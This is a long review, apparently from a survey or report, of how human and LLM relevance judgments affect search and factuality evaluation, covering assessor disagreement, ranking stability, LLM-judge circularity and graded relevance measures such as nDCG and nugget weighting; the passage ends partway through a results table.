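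Other disagreements came from what the assessors knew or assumed. The query "dog day afternoon meaning" could be about a phrase or the film of that name. Academics from outside the United States had trouble with American subjects. Nine passages went from "non-relevant" to "perfectly relevant", and some of these referred to their subject only as "it" or "they". In a passage retrieved for "do goldfish grow", one assessor might take "they" to mean goldfish, while another might give the passage no credit because it never names goldfish.

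Parry and colleagues also tested whether a written narrative would make assessors agree more. They chose three queries, with low, medium and high agreement, and had half the assessors judge by one narrative and half by another. Agreement was 79% higher on the medium-agreement query than on the low-agreement one, but only 1% higher on the high-agreement query than on the medium one. The researchers concluded that the wording of the query matters more than which narrative the assessors follow. Three queries are too few to settle that, though the result fits the airport case.

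People also disagree with themselves. In a 1964 study that Saracevic describes, 46 technical professionals judged which of 34 reports and patent disclosures were relevant to their own interests, then did it again a month later. Their two sets of judgments agreed only 54% of the time when they had the full documents, compared with 70% when they had only the citations, perhaps because longer texts offer more reasons to change one's mind. Each person was judging for themselves rather than interpreting someone else's question, so it seems that even the person with the need doesn't have a fixed list of what meets it.

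Agreement rises somewhat with expertise. In a 1967 study of diabetes research, agreement within groups of judges was 55 to 58% among scientists and medical experts, 50% among medical students, and 40 to 44% among medical librarians. Saracevic reads the whole literature as showing that experts agree more with each other and judge fewer items relevant.

Some apparent disagreement is error. In TREC's legal track, where teams searched for documents in simulated lawsuits, participants could appeal against a label to a senior lawyer. An analysis of those appeals, cited in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, found that most of the errors came from assessors clearly not following the guidelines. But participants appealed only when they thought a label was indisputably wrong, so the analysis could not have found many honest differences of opinion. Another study found that longer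 instructions did not reduce the number of errors.

The 2012 paper also shows which documents assessors tend to disagree about. When the first assessor called a document relevant, a second almost always agreed if many search engines had ranked it near the top, but disagreed about half the time if they had ranked it low. Claims probably follow the same pattern, with assessors disagreeing mostly about the asides, background facts and warnings that a relevance filter exists to sort.

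### Why the rankings survive

Averaging partly explains why Burgin saw large differences on individual questions but almost none in the averages. Suppose that replacing one assessor with another typically shifts the gap between two search engines by 0.10 on a single question, in either direction. Over 49 questions, these shifts mostly cancel. If they are independent, the typical shift in the average gap is 0.10 divided by the square root of 49, or about 0.014. An engine that leads by 0.05 will almost certainly keep its lead, but one that leads by 0.01 may not. A training procedure that rewards one answer at a time doesn't benefit from this averaging.

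Much of the disagreement also affects every system in the same way. A strict assessor who rejects half of what a lenient one accepts might lower one engine's precision from 0.60 to 0.30 and another's from 0.40 to 0.20, but the better engine is still ahead. This is why Voorhees warns in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that the absolute scores mean little and that only comparisons within one collection are sound.

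How evenly an assessor's errors are spread can matter more to the ranking of systems than how large they are. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* simulated two artificial second assessors for TREC-4 and compared each with the real one. The first changed labels at a fixed rate, regardless of how the search engines had ranked the document. It gave the systems half their real scores or less, but its ranking of them agreed well with the real assessor's (tau of 0.91 to 0.92). The second, like real assessors, was more likely to accept documents that many engines had ranked highly. Its scores were typically within 0.015 to 0.035 of the real ones, but its ranking was worse (tau of 0.85 to 0.87). It favored documents that similar engines all return, which raised those engines in the ranking at the expense of unusual ones.

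Assessors' errors may fall less evenly across systems in claim grading than in search evaluation. Search engines retrieve the same number of results from one fixed set of documents, but language models write their own claims, and the number varies. If assessors disagree mainly about asides, then much more of the score is in dispute for a model that writes long answers full of them than for one that answers in two sentences. Switching from a lenient judge to a strict one could then reorder the models even with thousands of questions, since the switch would shift the gap between them in the same direction on every question.

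### When the rankings change

Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, studied the effect of large, systematic mistakes by some assessors, a growing worry as researchers turned to crowd workers. Average scores remained stable, but the rankings of systems could change considerably. Simulated "liberal" assessors, who judge too many documents relevant, disrupted the rankings, while "conservative" ones, who judge too few relevant, left them stable.

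The TREC-4 table suggests why. About 82 of every 1,000 documents are relevant. A conservative assessor who misses half of them still produces a key with 41 correct entries and no false ones. A liberal assessor who wrongly accepts just 10% of the other 918 adds about 92 false entries, more than there are relevant documents, and a poor engine that happens to return those false entries will look good.

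In claim grading the proportions are reversed, because most claims in an answer are relevant, so the main concern is an overly strict judge. If 12 of every 100 claims are irrelevant, a rate within the range that FActScore's annotators found, a strict filter that catches all 12 but wrongly rejects 10% of the rest would also discard about 9 relevant claims. Only 58% of its "irrelevant" labels would be right, close to the 55% that Amatya and colleagues' annotators confirmed.

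Differences in assessors' expertise are another source of uneven error. *Relevance assessment* (Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues, 2008) compared "gold" judges, who were experts and had written the questions, with "silver" judges, who were experts but hadn't written them, and "bronze" judges, who were neither experts nor the questions' writers. The three groups agreed poorly on individual documents. The choice of group had small but consistent effects on the systems' scores and rankings, so adding more questions would not average them away. Most people who label claims for factuality research would count as bronze judges.

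Changing assessors can change which system wins a close contest, even when the assessors are careful. Tau gives every pair of systems equal weight, so it can stay high even when the order changes among the top systems, which people care about most. With 33 systems, reversing the order of the top six changes only 15 pairs and gives a tau of 0.943, slightly higher than Voorhees's average. That is an extreme case, and Voorhees found that swaps were fairly unlikely. But in a 1996 study with just two retrieval methods and seven questions, changing the judges did change the order of the two methods, whose scores were close throughout. The classic results therefore offer little assurance that a different assessor would agree when a developer announces that a new model beats the last one by a point on a factuality test.

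The most recent exception concerns search systems built on LLMs. Under Parry and colleagues' new judgments, older systems that match keywords kept almost exactly the same ranks. Systems that used an LLM to rank passages, or were trained to imitate one, moved the most, often downwards. Some of the pairs that swapped places most often, despite a large gap in scores, consisted of an LLM-based system and another kind of neural network. A system that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a keyword search dropped significantly, but its rank changed less when GPT-4o reordered results from a better search engine. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on an LLM's rankings, however, often moved up.

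One explanation is that the systems had adapted to the original assessors' tastes. Researchers use the 2019 collection heavily, and 32 papers at two conferences in 2024 cited it. They keep the designs that score well on it and train new models to copy the successful ones. Over several years, this could select for systems that share the original assessors' opinions about 43 queries, even without training on the labels themselves. The study also offers a more ordinary explanation for GPT-4o's fall. Models of this kind are sensitive to the order in which they receive the passages, and a keyword search gives them a worse order to start from. RankZephyr's makers had trained it to resist this effect, which is consistent with its better result. Both explanations could be true, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

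Mohtadi, Mackenzie and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the role given to an LLM judge rather than the human assessor. With large models as judges, the overall ranking of search systems stayed much the same whichever role the judge had, but with small models it was less stable. On one collection, the systems that changed rank were mostly neural rankers, and on the other they were mostly systems that retrieve documents to write an answer. These are the systems that researchers now most want to compare, and a high average tau may not mean that their rankings are stable.

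### A ceiling on measured performance

If two competent people disagree about what is relevant, no system can satisfy both, so a perfect score against one of them isn't a sensible goal. Voorhees had made this point about precision and recall, noting that humans cannot reach the theoretical maximum of 1.0. Parry and colleagues measured how well humans do score by treating their academics as a search engine. They sorted the passages for each query by the academics' grades and scored that order against the original labels using nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are at the top of the first ten results.

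When the researchers averaged the two academics' grades, the human ranking scored 0.81, give or take 0.05. It scored 0.79 when they used the higher of the two grades and 0.76 when they used the lower. The best automatic systems already scored between 0.78 and 0.80, so scores on the collection no longer distinguished them from people.

A score above 0.81 would therefore be suspicious, because a system that predicts the original assessors' labels better than other qualified people can may have learned something about those particular assessors. The researchers suggest that such a system might already be overfitting, and that test collections can expire. When they wrote, they knew of no system that scored above 0.81.

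The ceiling is approximate because it comes from eight people and 43 queries, and its margin of error is wide enough to include a system at 0.85. A larger panel might come closer to the original labels, because averaging more opinions removes more individual quirks. Clearer questions would probably raise the ceiling too, since these queries had no narratives and left more room for disagreement than the older TREC questions did.

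It also applies only to the top of the list. Counting only passages that someone had judged, the academics' first 100 results contained 86% of the relevant ones, against 67 to 69% for the best automatic systems. The academics had an advantage because they had read the passages in the re-judged pool. But differences of opinion are much too small to explain the gap, and the automatic systems missed passages that both the old and new assessors judged relevant.

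## Can a language model replace the human assessor?

Judging relevance by hand is slow and expensive. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) report in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* that assessors spent more than 700 hours judging about 86,000 documents for the 50 questions of one TREC test, which cost around $15,000. An LLM judge costs far less, so researchers have tested whether its judgments lead to the same conclusions as human judgments.

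When LLMs judge the relevance of documents, their judgments rank a mixed group of search engines much as human judgments do. They are less reliable for choosing among the best engines, and they probably favour engines built on similar models. There is much less evidence on how well LLMs judge the relevance of claims. It comes mainly from two small audits, and in both, more than 40% of the claims that the LLM rejected as irrelevant were relevant.

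### The case for replacement

Microsoft's case for LLM judges starts with the problem that hired labellers who misunderstand what searchers want will keep making the same mistake, however many labels Microsoft buys from them. For example, someone who types the name of a website usually wants to go there, and labellers who don't realise this give the search engine no credit for returning it. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative that Microsoft uses for Bing. The researchers collected a small set of careful labels from real searchers, tried different models and prompts, and kept the combination that best matched those labels. The LLM agreed with the searchers more often than any group of human labellers did, and crowd workers agreed least.

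Outsiders can't check the Bing results, but Thomas and colleagues also tested an LLM on 3,000 question-document pairs from a 2004 TREC collection. With their simplest prompt, kappa between the LLM and the TREC assessors was 0.38. Adding a line that told the LLM it was a search quality rater lowered kappa to 0.32. Simple paraphrases of a prompt also changed the LLM's accuracy unpredictably, so the researchers still recommend checking it against good human labels.

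Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) built *UMBRELA*, an open version of Microsoft's method. They prompt the model to consider what the searcher probably wanted, rate how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy it is, and then grade it from 0 to 3.

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tried UMBRELA in that year's TREC. Nineteen teams submitted 77 sets of search results for 301 questions from Bing's logs. The organisers released the questions only a few weeks before the deadline, so GPT-4o, which UMBRELA used, was unlikely to have seen relevance labels for them in training. NIST's assessors judged 27 of the questions without help from the LLM, and UMBRELA judged the same 27. Kendall's tau between the system rankings from the two sets of judgments was 0.89 when the researchers scored the first 20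 results and 0.94 for the first 100. These values are close to what Voorhees found when one human assessor replaced another.

The labels themselves differed more. UMBRELA was more lenient, placing an average of 110 passages per question in the top two grades, while the assessors placed 84. Averaging over questions also hid a lot of disagreement. When Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the systems on one question at a time, the mean tau was only 0.55.

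The researchers also tried having the LLM help the assessors instead of replacing them. In one version, the assessors saw only the passages that UMBRELA hadn't rejected, which cut the number to judge by about 40%. In another, they also saw UMBRELA's grades and could change them. Neither version's rankings were clearly closer to the fully manual ones than UMBRELA's own, so the researchers saw no obvious benefit from the human work.

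Seeing UMBRELA's grades may have influenced the assessors, however. The mean tau on single questions was 0.72 when they could see the grades, though these were different questions from the 27 they judged without help. *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar case, in which an expert reviewed an LLM's labels for a Brazilian legal collection and agreed with all of them. The collection's creators suspected confirmation bias.

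The TREC study had no second human assessor, so it can't show whether UMBRELA differed from NIST's assessors more than another person would have. Fernandes and colleagues could make that comparison because four auditors at Brazil's federal court of accounts and three LLMs each judged the same 812 pairs of queries and legal documents. Kappa between the LLMs and the auditors ranged from 0.32 to 0.53, and the LLMs graded too generously. But when the researchers ranked 15 search systems by measures that reward putting relevant results near the top, tau between the LLM and auditor rankings was often above 0.90. Some of the LLM rankings were closer to the auditors' combined ranking than an individual auditor's was, even though each auditor had contributed to the combined one. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because eight of the 15 systems were versions of the same keyword search and the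 others used newer methods.

The LLM judges did worse when Fernandes and colleagues scored the systems by precision and recall, and the researchers advise against using LLM judges for those two measures. Factuality graders rely on precision and recall, so the best results for LLM judges of documents may not hold when LLMs judge claims.

### High agreement overall, low agreement at the top

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reexamined the TREC results. They confirmed the high overall tau, but it fell to 0.51 among the 20 systems that human assessors had ranked highest. The assessors ranked UMBRELA's top-ranked system fifth, and UMBRELA ranked theirs sixth.

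Both values of tau can be right because the top 20 systems make up a small share of all the pairs. Clarke and Dietz counted 75 systems, which form 2,775 pairs. An overall tau of 0.89 means that UMBRELA's labels and the assessors' labels ranked roughly 153 of those pairs in opposite orders. The top 20 systems form only 190 pairs, and a tau of 0.51 means that about 47 of them were ranked in opposite orders. Pairs within the top 20 are therefore 7% of all pairs but account for about 30% of the disagreements.

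Most of the other pairs are easy to order because some systems were so much worse than the rest that almost any judge would notice. The best systems have similar scores, so a few different labels can change their order. If UMBRELA had put the top 20 in random order and left every other pair as it was, the overall tau would still have been about 0.86. Faggioli and colleagues got the same figure in 2023 with GPT-3.5 on an earlier TREC collection, and still advised against replacing human assessors.

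The low tau among the top systems doesn't necessarily mean the LLM judged badly. It is based on only 27 questions, and two people might also have disagreed about systems with such similar scores. But the overall 0.89 comes mostly from easier comparisons, so a researcher can't rely on it to show that a new system beats the best existing ones.

### When the judge resembles the system

Ian Soboroff of NIST made a more basic objection in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). Soboroff argues that finding relevant documents and judging their relevance are the same task, so an LLM that can label documents can also rank them. If its labels serve as the answer key, no search engine can score higher than the LLM, even if people find the engine's results more useful. Two months later, Soboroff was still one of the researchers on the TREC study of UMBRELA.

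An evaluation becomes circular when the judge resembles the system it judges, because the score then partly measures how much two similar models agree. This can happen when the same model is both the judge and the system being judged, when developers train a search engine on the judge's labels, or, more gradually, when developers keep whichever designs the judge scores highly.

Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo entered a system in the 2024 test to demonstrate the problem. The team pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had it compare the highest-graded passages in pairs. Those comparisons mainly determined the order of the system's results. The system ranked fifth under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under the human assessors' grades. The team's prompt differed from UMBRELA's, so exploiting an LLM judge doesn't require knowing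 exactly how it works.

Developers also have honest reasons to use an LLM judge inside a search engine. The same team used one to reorder the results of the organisers' standard system, which rose from ninth to fourth place with the human assessors. Clarke and Dietz therefore simulated what would happen if everyone did this, by reordering every system's results according to UMBRELA's own labels. The human scores generally improved, but UMBRELA and the assessors agreed much less about which systems were better:

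| Systems compared | Tau as submitted | Tau after reordering by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 when graded by UMBRELA, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when graded by the assessors. This is an extreme case, because the systems used the same labels that were used to grade them. A developer who used a similar model with a different prompt would probably see less inflation.

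Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether LLM judges favour LLM-based search systems in general. They made an "oracle" ranking by sorting documents by their human labels, then made worse versions by swapping some of the best results with some of the worst. On a set of questions from 2019, when the human labels were used for scoring, the best oracle scored 0.892 and the best LLM-based system 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the scores were 0.864 and 0.947, reversing the order. The winning system was built on a Gemini model, but Gemini 1.5 Pro also scored every other LLM-based system above the best oracle, including those built on different models.

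This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. Balog and colleagues built the oracles from the same human labels that scored them, which gave the oracles an advantage that would disappear under any other judge. A second person would also disagree with some of those labels and lower the oracles' scores. The academics in Parry and colleagues' study scored only 0.81 on the same 2019 questions. Separating bias towards LLMs from ordinary disagreement would require a second group of people to score the same rankings.

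Balog and colleagues found no sign that the judge favoured text written by AI. They had one Gemini model rewrite the documents in 4,000 question-document pairs, and another gave the new versions slightly lower grades overall. The similarity that matters may therefore be in how models assess relevance rather than how they write. However, the researchers tested only this pair of models.

Circularity can also enter without anyone trying to exploit it. Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, tested Jev, a new and cheap model that returns decisions instead of text. It did well as a judge, with a tau of 0.90 to 0.93 on two collections with human labels. They then used Jev to reorder the results of a keyword search, and the score rose from 0.33 to 0.63. However, an LLM had produced the labels for this test, and an earlier check had found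 that they agreed poorly with human labels (a kappa of 0.31). Much of the improvement may be real, since keyword search is easy to beat, but the score measures agreement with another model's labels.

More capable models will probably make fewer mistakes as judges, but they won't remove this problem, because developers can run an LLM judge inside a search engine, which they can't do with NIST's assessors.

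### Inserted words, highlighted passages and assumed roles

An LLM judge can also give the right label for a bad reason, such as that the passage repeats words from the query. In 2024, Marwah Alaofi and colleagues inserted query words at random positions in irrelevant passages. Balog and colleagues report that most of the LLMs tested were somewhat prone to labeling these passages relevant.

The experiment shows that the weakness exists, but not how much it matters in ordinary use. Few honest writers scatter query words at random, so the main danger is text that someone, or some training process, has shaped to score well with the judge. Matching words can mislead people too. One question in the 2024 TREC test asked why cancer rates are higher "on the east coast". A NIST assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, which UMBRELA had marked as irrelevant.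 In another case, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a passage that described the Roman general Marius without naming him, but a NIST assessor rejected it. These are only two examples, but they show that UMBRELA does more than match words. A fairer test of the weakness would give the altered passages to people as well as to current models.

In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) examined the reasons for judgments more directly. They used two collections of Wikipedia articles in which human assessors had highlighted all the text relevant to each of 120 queries. They gave LLMs six worked examples, asked them to pick out the relevant text in other articles, and measured how much of it matched the human highlighting. The match was often poor, especially when only a short passage in a long article was relevant or when the relevant text was in several places. When the researchers asked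 only whether an article was relevant, some models accepted too many articles, while larger and newer ones rejected too many. They concluded that LLMs can greatly reduce human assessors' work but can't replace them.

The text a model extracted as relevant may not be what led it to its label, because separate prompts asked for the text and the yes-or-no label. Two people would also highlight somewhat different passages. But the difficulty with short passages is a bad sign for factuality grading, where a judge may have to recognise one useful sentence in a long answer.

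Mohtadi, Mackenzie and colleagues found that giving an LLM judge a different role usually left its labels close to the standard ones. This stability is reassuring for anyone worried about the wording of a prompt, but it doesn't show that the labels are right. It also suggests that a developer can't recreate a varied panel of people by assigning roles to one model. Using several models may not solve this either because, as Faggioli and colleagues point out, many of them learned from similar web pages and may make similar mistakes. Mohtadi and colleagues did find instability in the smaller of the six models they tested, which came from the GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, but this may be less of a problem today because all six are now well behind the best available.

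### From documents to claims

A relevance filter for claims works on much shorter texts, and its mistakes directly change an answer's score. Song and colleagues tested SAFE's filter on 211 claims that SAFE had extracted from five texts, and it removed 11% of them. The researchers judged that 58% of the removed claims were relevant and that the rest were tautologies, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace", or weren't claims at all. So the filter removed no true statements about something else, which are what it was meant to catch.

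The percentages are consistent with 14 of 24 removed claims being relevant. With so small a sample, the true share of removals that were wrong could plausibly be from about 40% to 75%. The researchers were also judging a competitor to their own system, and they didn't report whether SAFE kept any irrelevant claims.

Whether SAFE made a mistake in Song and colleagues' published example also depends on what "relevant" means. Someone had asked what the insides of the most beautifully decorated castles looked like, and SAFE removed as irrelevant the claim that Castello Maniace in Sicily was built from 1232 to 1239. Song and colleagues count this as a mistake because the claim is about a castle that helps to answer the question. The construction date would probably be irrelevant under the rule that Amatya and colleagues later gave their annotators, because nobody had asked for it.

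Amatya and colleagues checked their own filter on a larger set of 300 claims. Both annotators gave a relevance label to 266 of them and agreed on 84% of these, with a kappa of 0.54. The LLM's kappa was 0.62 with one annotator and 0.53 with the other, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, and by that standard it could replace either of them.

Its errors, however, were almost all in the same direction. On the 224 claims where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 99% of the LLM's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

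| | Annotators: relevant | Annotators: irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM: relevant | 157 | 2 | 159 |
| LLM: irrelevant | 29 | 36 | 65 |
| Total | 186 | 38 | 224 |

The filter let through only about two irrelevant claims but wrongly rejected about 29 relevant ones. A claim it keeps is almost certainly relevant, but its rejections are correct only a little more than half the time. The filter is therefore good at preventing irrelevant claims from earning credit, but counts of irrelevant claims based on its labels are probably too high.

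Mistaken removals lower the filtered score. On the broader set of fact-seeking instructions, the filter reduced the untrained model's supported claims from 19.9 to 15.9 per answer and its precision from 0.62 to 0.49. If 45% of those removals were mistakes, about 1.8 of the 4 lost claims should have stayed, and precision would have fallen only to about 0.55, a drop of about 7 points instead of 13.

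That estimate assumes that removed claims still count in the total, so that wrongly removing a true claim lowers precision as much as calling it false. Amatya and colleagues don't state this, but it seems likely from their figures. On these instructions, for every model that answered at length, precision fell by almost the same proportion as the number of supported claims, as happens when the total stays fixed. The match is looser for biographies. If removed claims were also excluded from the total, a wrong removal would lower precision less.

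The strictness of this filter is surprising, because UMBRELA and the LLMs in the Brazilian study were too lenient with documents. The filter may be stricter because it grades each claim outside the context of the answer. A castle's construction date can look irrelevant alone, but less so in a paragraph that recommends visiting the castle. The prompts and models also differed, so developers can't apply one correction to all LLM judges on the assumption that they are generally lenient or generally strict.

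The audit has several limits:

- **The annotators were two of the researchers.** They were investigating whether factuality scores reward irrelevant claims, so they may have been inclined to see irrelevance. If so, the filter is even less accurate than 55% suggests.
- **Their rule favoured "irrelevant".** They had to choose that label when unsure, and a more lenient rule would probably have confirmed fewer of the removals.
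- **They balanced the sample by label.** They aimed for equal numbers of claims that the LLM had called relevant and irrelevant, so the 84% agreement and the kappas don't describe ordinary answers. This affects the 99% and 55% less, because each covers only one of the LLM's labels. But the sample was also balanced between supported and unsupported claims, and removing supported ones is what lowers the score. The 55% could be too high or too low for those.
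- **The 55% leaves out disputed claims.** It covers only claims on which the annotators agreed, and it rests on about 65 "irrelevant" labels, so the margin of error is about 12 points either way.

The sample is also too small, at 50 claims from each of the six models, to show whether the filter treats all models equally. If the filter wrongly removes more claims from models that give more background, it could change which model ranks first, and this audit would be unlikely to detect this bias.

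## Should relevance be a yes-or-no label or a matter of degree?

A relevance filter either keeps a claim or drops it. The date when Castello Maniace was built therefore earns either as much credit as a description of the castle's rooms or none at all. A grader could instead give the date a little credit, because it may interest someone reading about castles even though they didn't ask for it. Search researchers worked out how to score documents this way more than twenty years ago, and others have since applied the idea to facts. Grading by degree helps catch answers that get their main point wrong. But someone has to decide how much more the main point is worth than everything else, and there is still no accepted basis for that decision.

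### Marginal and highly relevant documents

Sormunen (2002), in *Liberal relevance criteria of TREC*, examined what kinds of documents met TREC's low bar for relevance. Six master's students re-judged documents for 38 questions from TREC-7 and TREC-8 using four grades. A marginal document pointed to the topic but contained no more information about it than the question did. A fairly relevant one added information without covering the topic fully, and a highly relevant one covered all or most of the topic's themes. About half of the documents the students found relevant were only marginal.

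TREC's own list of relevant documents looks even weaker. Järvelin and Kekäläinen, in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* (2002), print the students' verdicts on the 2,772 documents that TREC's assessors had accepted:

| Students' grade | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 691 | 25% |
| Marginal | 1,004 | 36% |
| Fairly relevant | 724 | 26% |
| Highly relevant | 353 | 13% |

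A search engine could therefore find 61% of TREC's relevant documents without returning any that the students rated above marginal. Some of the 691 rejections are probably ordinary disagreement between assessors, but such disagreement doesn't explain the marginal documents, which the students accepted.

Järvelin and Kekäläinen's remedy was to give each document a gain according to its grade, such as 0, 1, 2 or 3. Cumulated gain is the sum of the gains down to a given place in the results. Discounted cumulated gain (DCG) also divides each gain by the logarithm of the document's rank, because fewer people read that far down. For a list of n results, where G₁ is the gain of the first:

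DCG = G₁ + G₂ / log₂ 2 + G₃ / log₂ 3 + … + Gₙ / log₂ n

The normalised version, nDCG, divides this by the DCG of the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1:

nDCG = DCG / ideal DCG

Suppose a question has three relevant documents, one of each grade, and a search engine returns them in the worst order, with the marginal one first and the highly relevant one last. The first two results count in full because the logarithm of 2 to base 2 is 1.

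- DCG = 1 + 2/1 + 3/1.585 = 4.89
- Ideal DCG = 3 + 2/1 + 1/1.585 = 5.63
- nDCG = 4.89 / 5.63 = 0.87

This score depends heavily on the gains. Järvelin and Kekäläinen also tried gains of 1, 10 and 100, which would lower the same ranking's score to 0.67. With a yes-or-no label, all three documents have a gain of 1, so even the worst order scores a perfect 1.

The choice of gains can also change how systems rank. When Järvelin and Kekäläinen scored five sets of TREC-7 results on 20 questions, the top two were almost level under equal gains, with average nDCG scores of 0.335 and 0.331. Under gains of 1, 10 and 100, the leader's margin widened, with scores of 0.279 and 0.247, and the fourth-place system fell to last. Twenty questions are too few to say much about those five systems, but Voorhees had also found in 2001 that the order of systems changed with the weight given to highly relevant documents.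 Järvelin and Kekäläinen concede that any set of gains is arbitrary, but argue that treating all relevant documents as equal is also arbitrary and harder to defend. They recommend trying several sets of gains to see whether the result holds.

### Vital and okay facts

*Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes the pilot test in which NIST began grading facts. The test used 25 questions, such as "Who is Colin Powell?" An assessor read the answers from eight systems, listed the facts, or "nuggets", and marked as vital those that any good definition must include. A system could include or leave out the rest, which NIST later called "okay", without consequence. Recall was the share of vital nuggets that an answer contained.

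Precision was harder to define because the assessors couldn't count all the facts in an answer. Voorhees asks how many facts are in a fragment saying that someone stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of "Rear Window". She based precision on length instead, allowing an answer 100 characters for each vital or okay nugget it contained and lowering its precision if it ran over.

For the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the assessor listed six nuggets and marked three as vital, namely that Reeve was an actor, his accident, and his treatment. One answer contained the first two and one okay nugget. Its recall was 2/3, and it could run to 300 characters before losing precision. The okay nugget increased the length allowance but not recall. Under F1@K, it would have counted as much towards recall as the fact that Reeve was an actor.

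Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) point out in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* that a strict split between vital and okay nuggets is crude. For a 2005 question about the F16 fighter jet, the only vital nugget was that the first ones were built in 1974. An answer without this date scored zero, whatever else it included. Across three years of TREC tests, the median system scored zero on 107 of 189 questions, which made it hard to tell a poor system from a slightly better one.

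Lin and Demner-Fushman kept NIST's nuggets but asked nine more people to label each one vital or okay. A nugget's weight is the number of people who called it vital, divided by the highest number that any nugget for that question received. For a question about AARP, the American organisation for older people, the ten sets of labels gave these weights:

| Nugget | NIST's label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
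| Largest seniors' organisation | Vital | 1.0 |
| Members must be 50 or over | Vital | 0.9 |
| More than 30 million members | Vital | 0.8 |
| Largest dues-paying organisation | Vital | 0.7 |
| Volunteers do most of its work | Okay | 0.2 |
| Spends heavily on research and education | Okay | 0.1 |
| Receives millions for product endorsements | Okay | 0.1 |
| Receives millions from product endorsements | Okay | 0.1 |
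| Shortened its name to attract baby boomers | Okay | 0.0 |

Recall becomes the total weight of the nuggets in the answer divided by the total weight of all the nuggets, or 3.9 in this case. An answer that mentioned only the volunteers and the research spending would score 0.3/3.9, or 0.08, instead of 0 under NIST's rule. The list also appears to contain the same fact twice, and both copies count. NIST's assessors wrote these lists as notes for themselves, and voting on the entries doesn't fix mistakes in them.

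Weighting by votes made the ranking of systems more representative of individual opinions. Lin and Demner-Fushman compared the ranking from NIST's labels with the ranking from each new person's labels, and Kendall's tau averaged between 0.88 and 0.92, depending on the year. It averaged 0.93 to 0.94 when they compared the weighted ranking with each person's. Some of this gain is automatic, because each person's votes are part of the weights. Adding a second person produced most of the improvement in tau, but the number of questions with a median score of zero kept falling until about five people had voted.

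NIST tried the method in its 2006 test. *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Dang and Lin, 2007) reports the results and shows how little people can agree about what is vital. For a question on Prince Edward's wedding, NIST collected nine sets of labels for six facts. The fact most often labelled vital, that the couple married in St George's Chapel, Windsor, got six of the nine votes. Three other facts, that the couple had a long courtship, that the Queen was delighted and that she gave them a title, got three or four votes each, with mostly different people choosing each one. One of the nine sets came from the assessor who had written the list and was labelling it again. That assessor changed the long courtship from vital to okay.

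Despite this, the weighted scores separated the systems better. NIST found a statistically significant difference in 617 of 1,711 pairs of systems using the weights, compared with 557 using one assessor's labels. The extra labelling took each person a couple of hours.

Dang and Lin also raise the objection that the weights describe a "mythical average user" who may not resemble anyone. One alternative is to score the answer separately against each person's labels and average the scores, so that every score reflects what somebody wanted. The two methods gave almost the same results, with a correlation of 0.985 across individual answers. Developers can therefore use the weights, which provide more information about each fact, and still get scores close to those based on individual opinions.

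### Giving the job to a language model

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoNuggetizer, a system that uses an LLM for every step. Given a question and a set of documents, the LLM writes a list of nuggets and labels each one vital or okay. It then decides whether an answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) compared AutoNuggetizer with human assessors in TREC's 2024 test of systems that retrieve documents and write an answer from them. NIST's assessors created the nuggets with some automatic help and matched them to the answers by hand. The automated scores agreed better with this mostly manual evaluation when the LLM only did the matching than when it also wrote the nuggets. The LLM was stricter than the assessors about whether an answer contained a nugget. Its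 matching was not noticeably closer to theirs when the nuggets had started as LLM drafts.

Full automation has more steps that can go wrong, so some loss of agreement was likely. Even so, the result suggests that it is safer to have an LLM check whether an answer contains a given fact than to have it decide which facts the answer should contain. The latter is a decision about relevance, and factuality graders that build their own reference lists leave that decision to an LLM.

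### One wrong claim among twenty

An answer to "How many planets are in the solar system?" might make 20 claims about the number of planets and their names, order and sizes. If its only mistake is saying there are nine planets, its factual precision is 19/20, or 0.95. It would get the same score if it correctly said there were eight but put Venus and Earth in the wrong order. Wanner and colleagues use this example to argue that graders should distinguish between the two mistakes.

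The test used 6,733 questions, of which 3,000 had a single correct answer and the rest were open-ended, such as requests for a biography. GPT-4o answered each question in a paragraph, then made two altered copies, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it falsified. For example, when asked which tribe Geronimo belonged to, it answered Apache. It left out the sentence that said so in one copy and changed "Apache" to "Sioux" in the other.

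To grade the answers, GPT-4o labelled each claim vital, okay or less important. Its instructions were to ignore whether the claim was true, so "there are nine planets" would still be vital. Vital precision is the share of vital claims that are supported. Vital recall uses a separate list of nuggets, which AutoNuggetizer drew from source documents, and is the share of vital nuggets that the answer contains. The average scores, in percent, were:

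| Questions | Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
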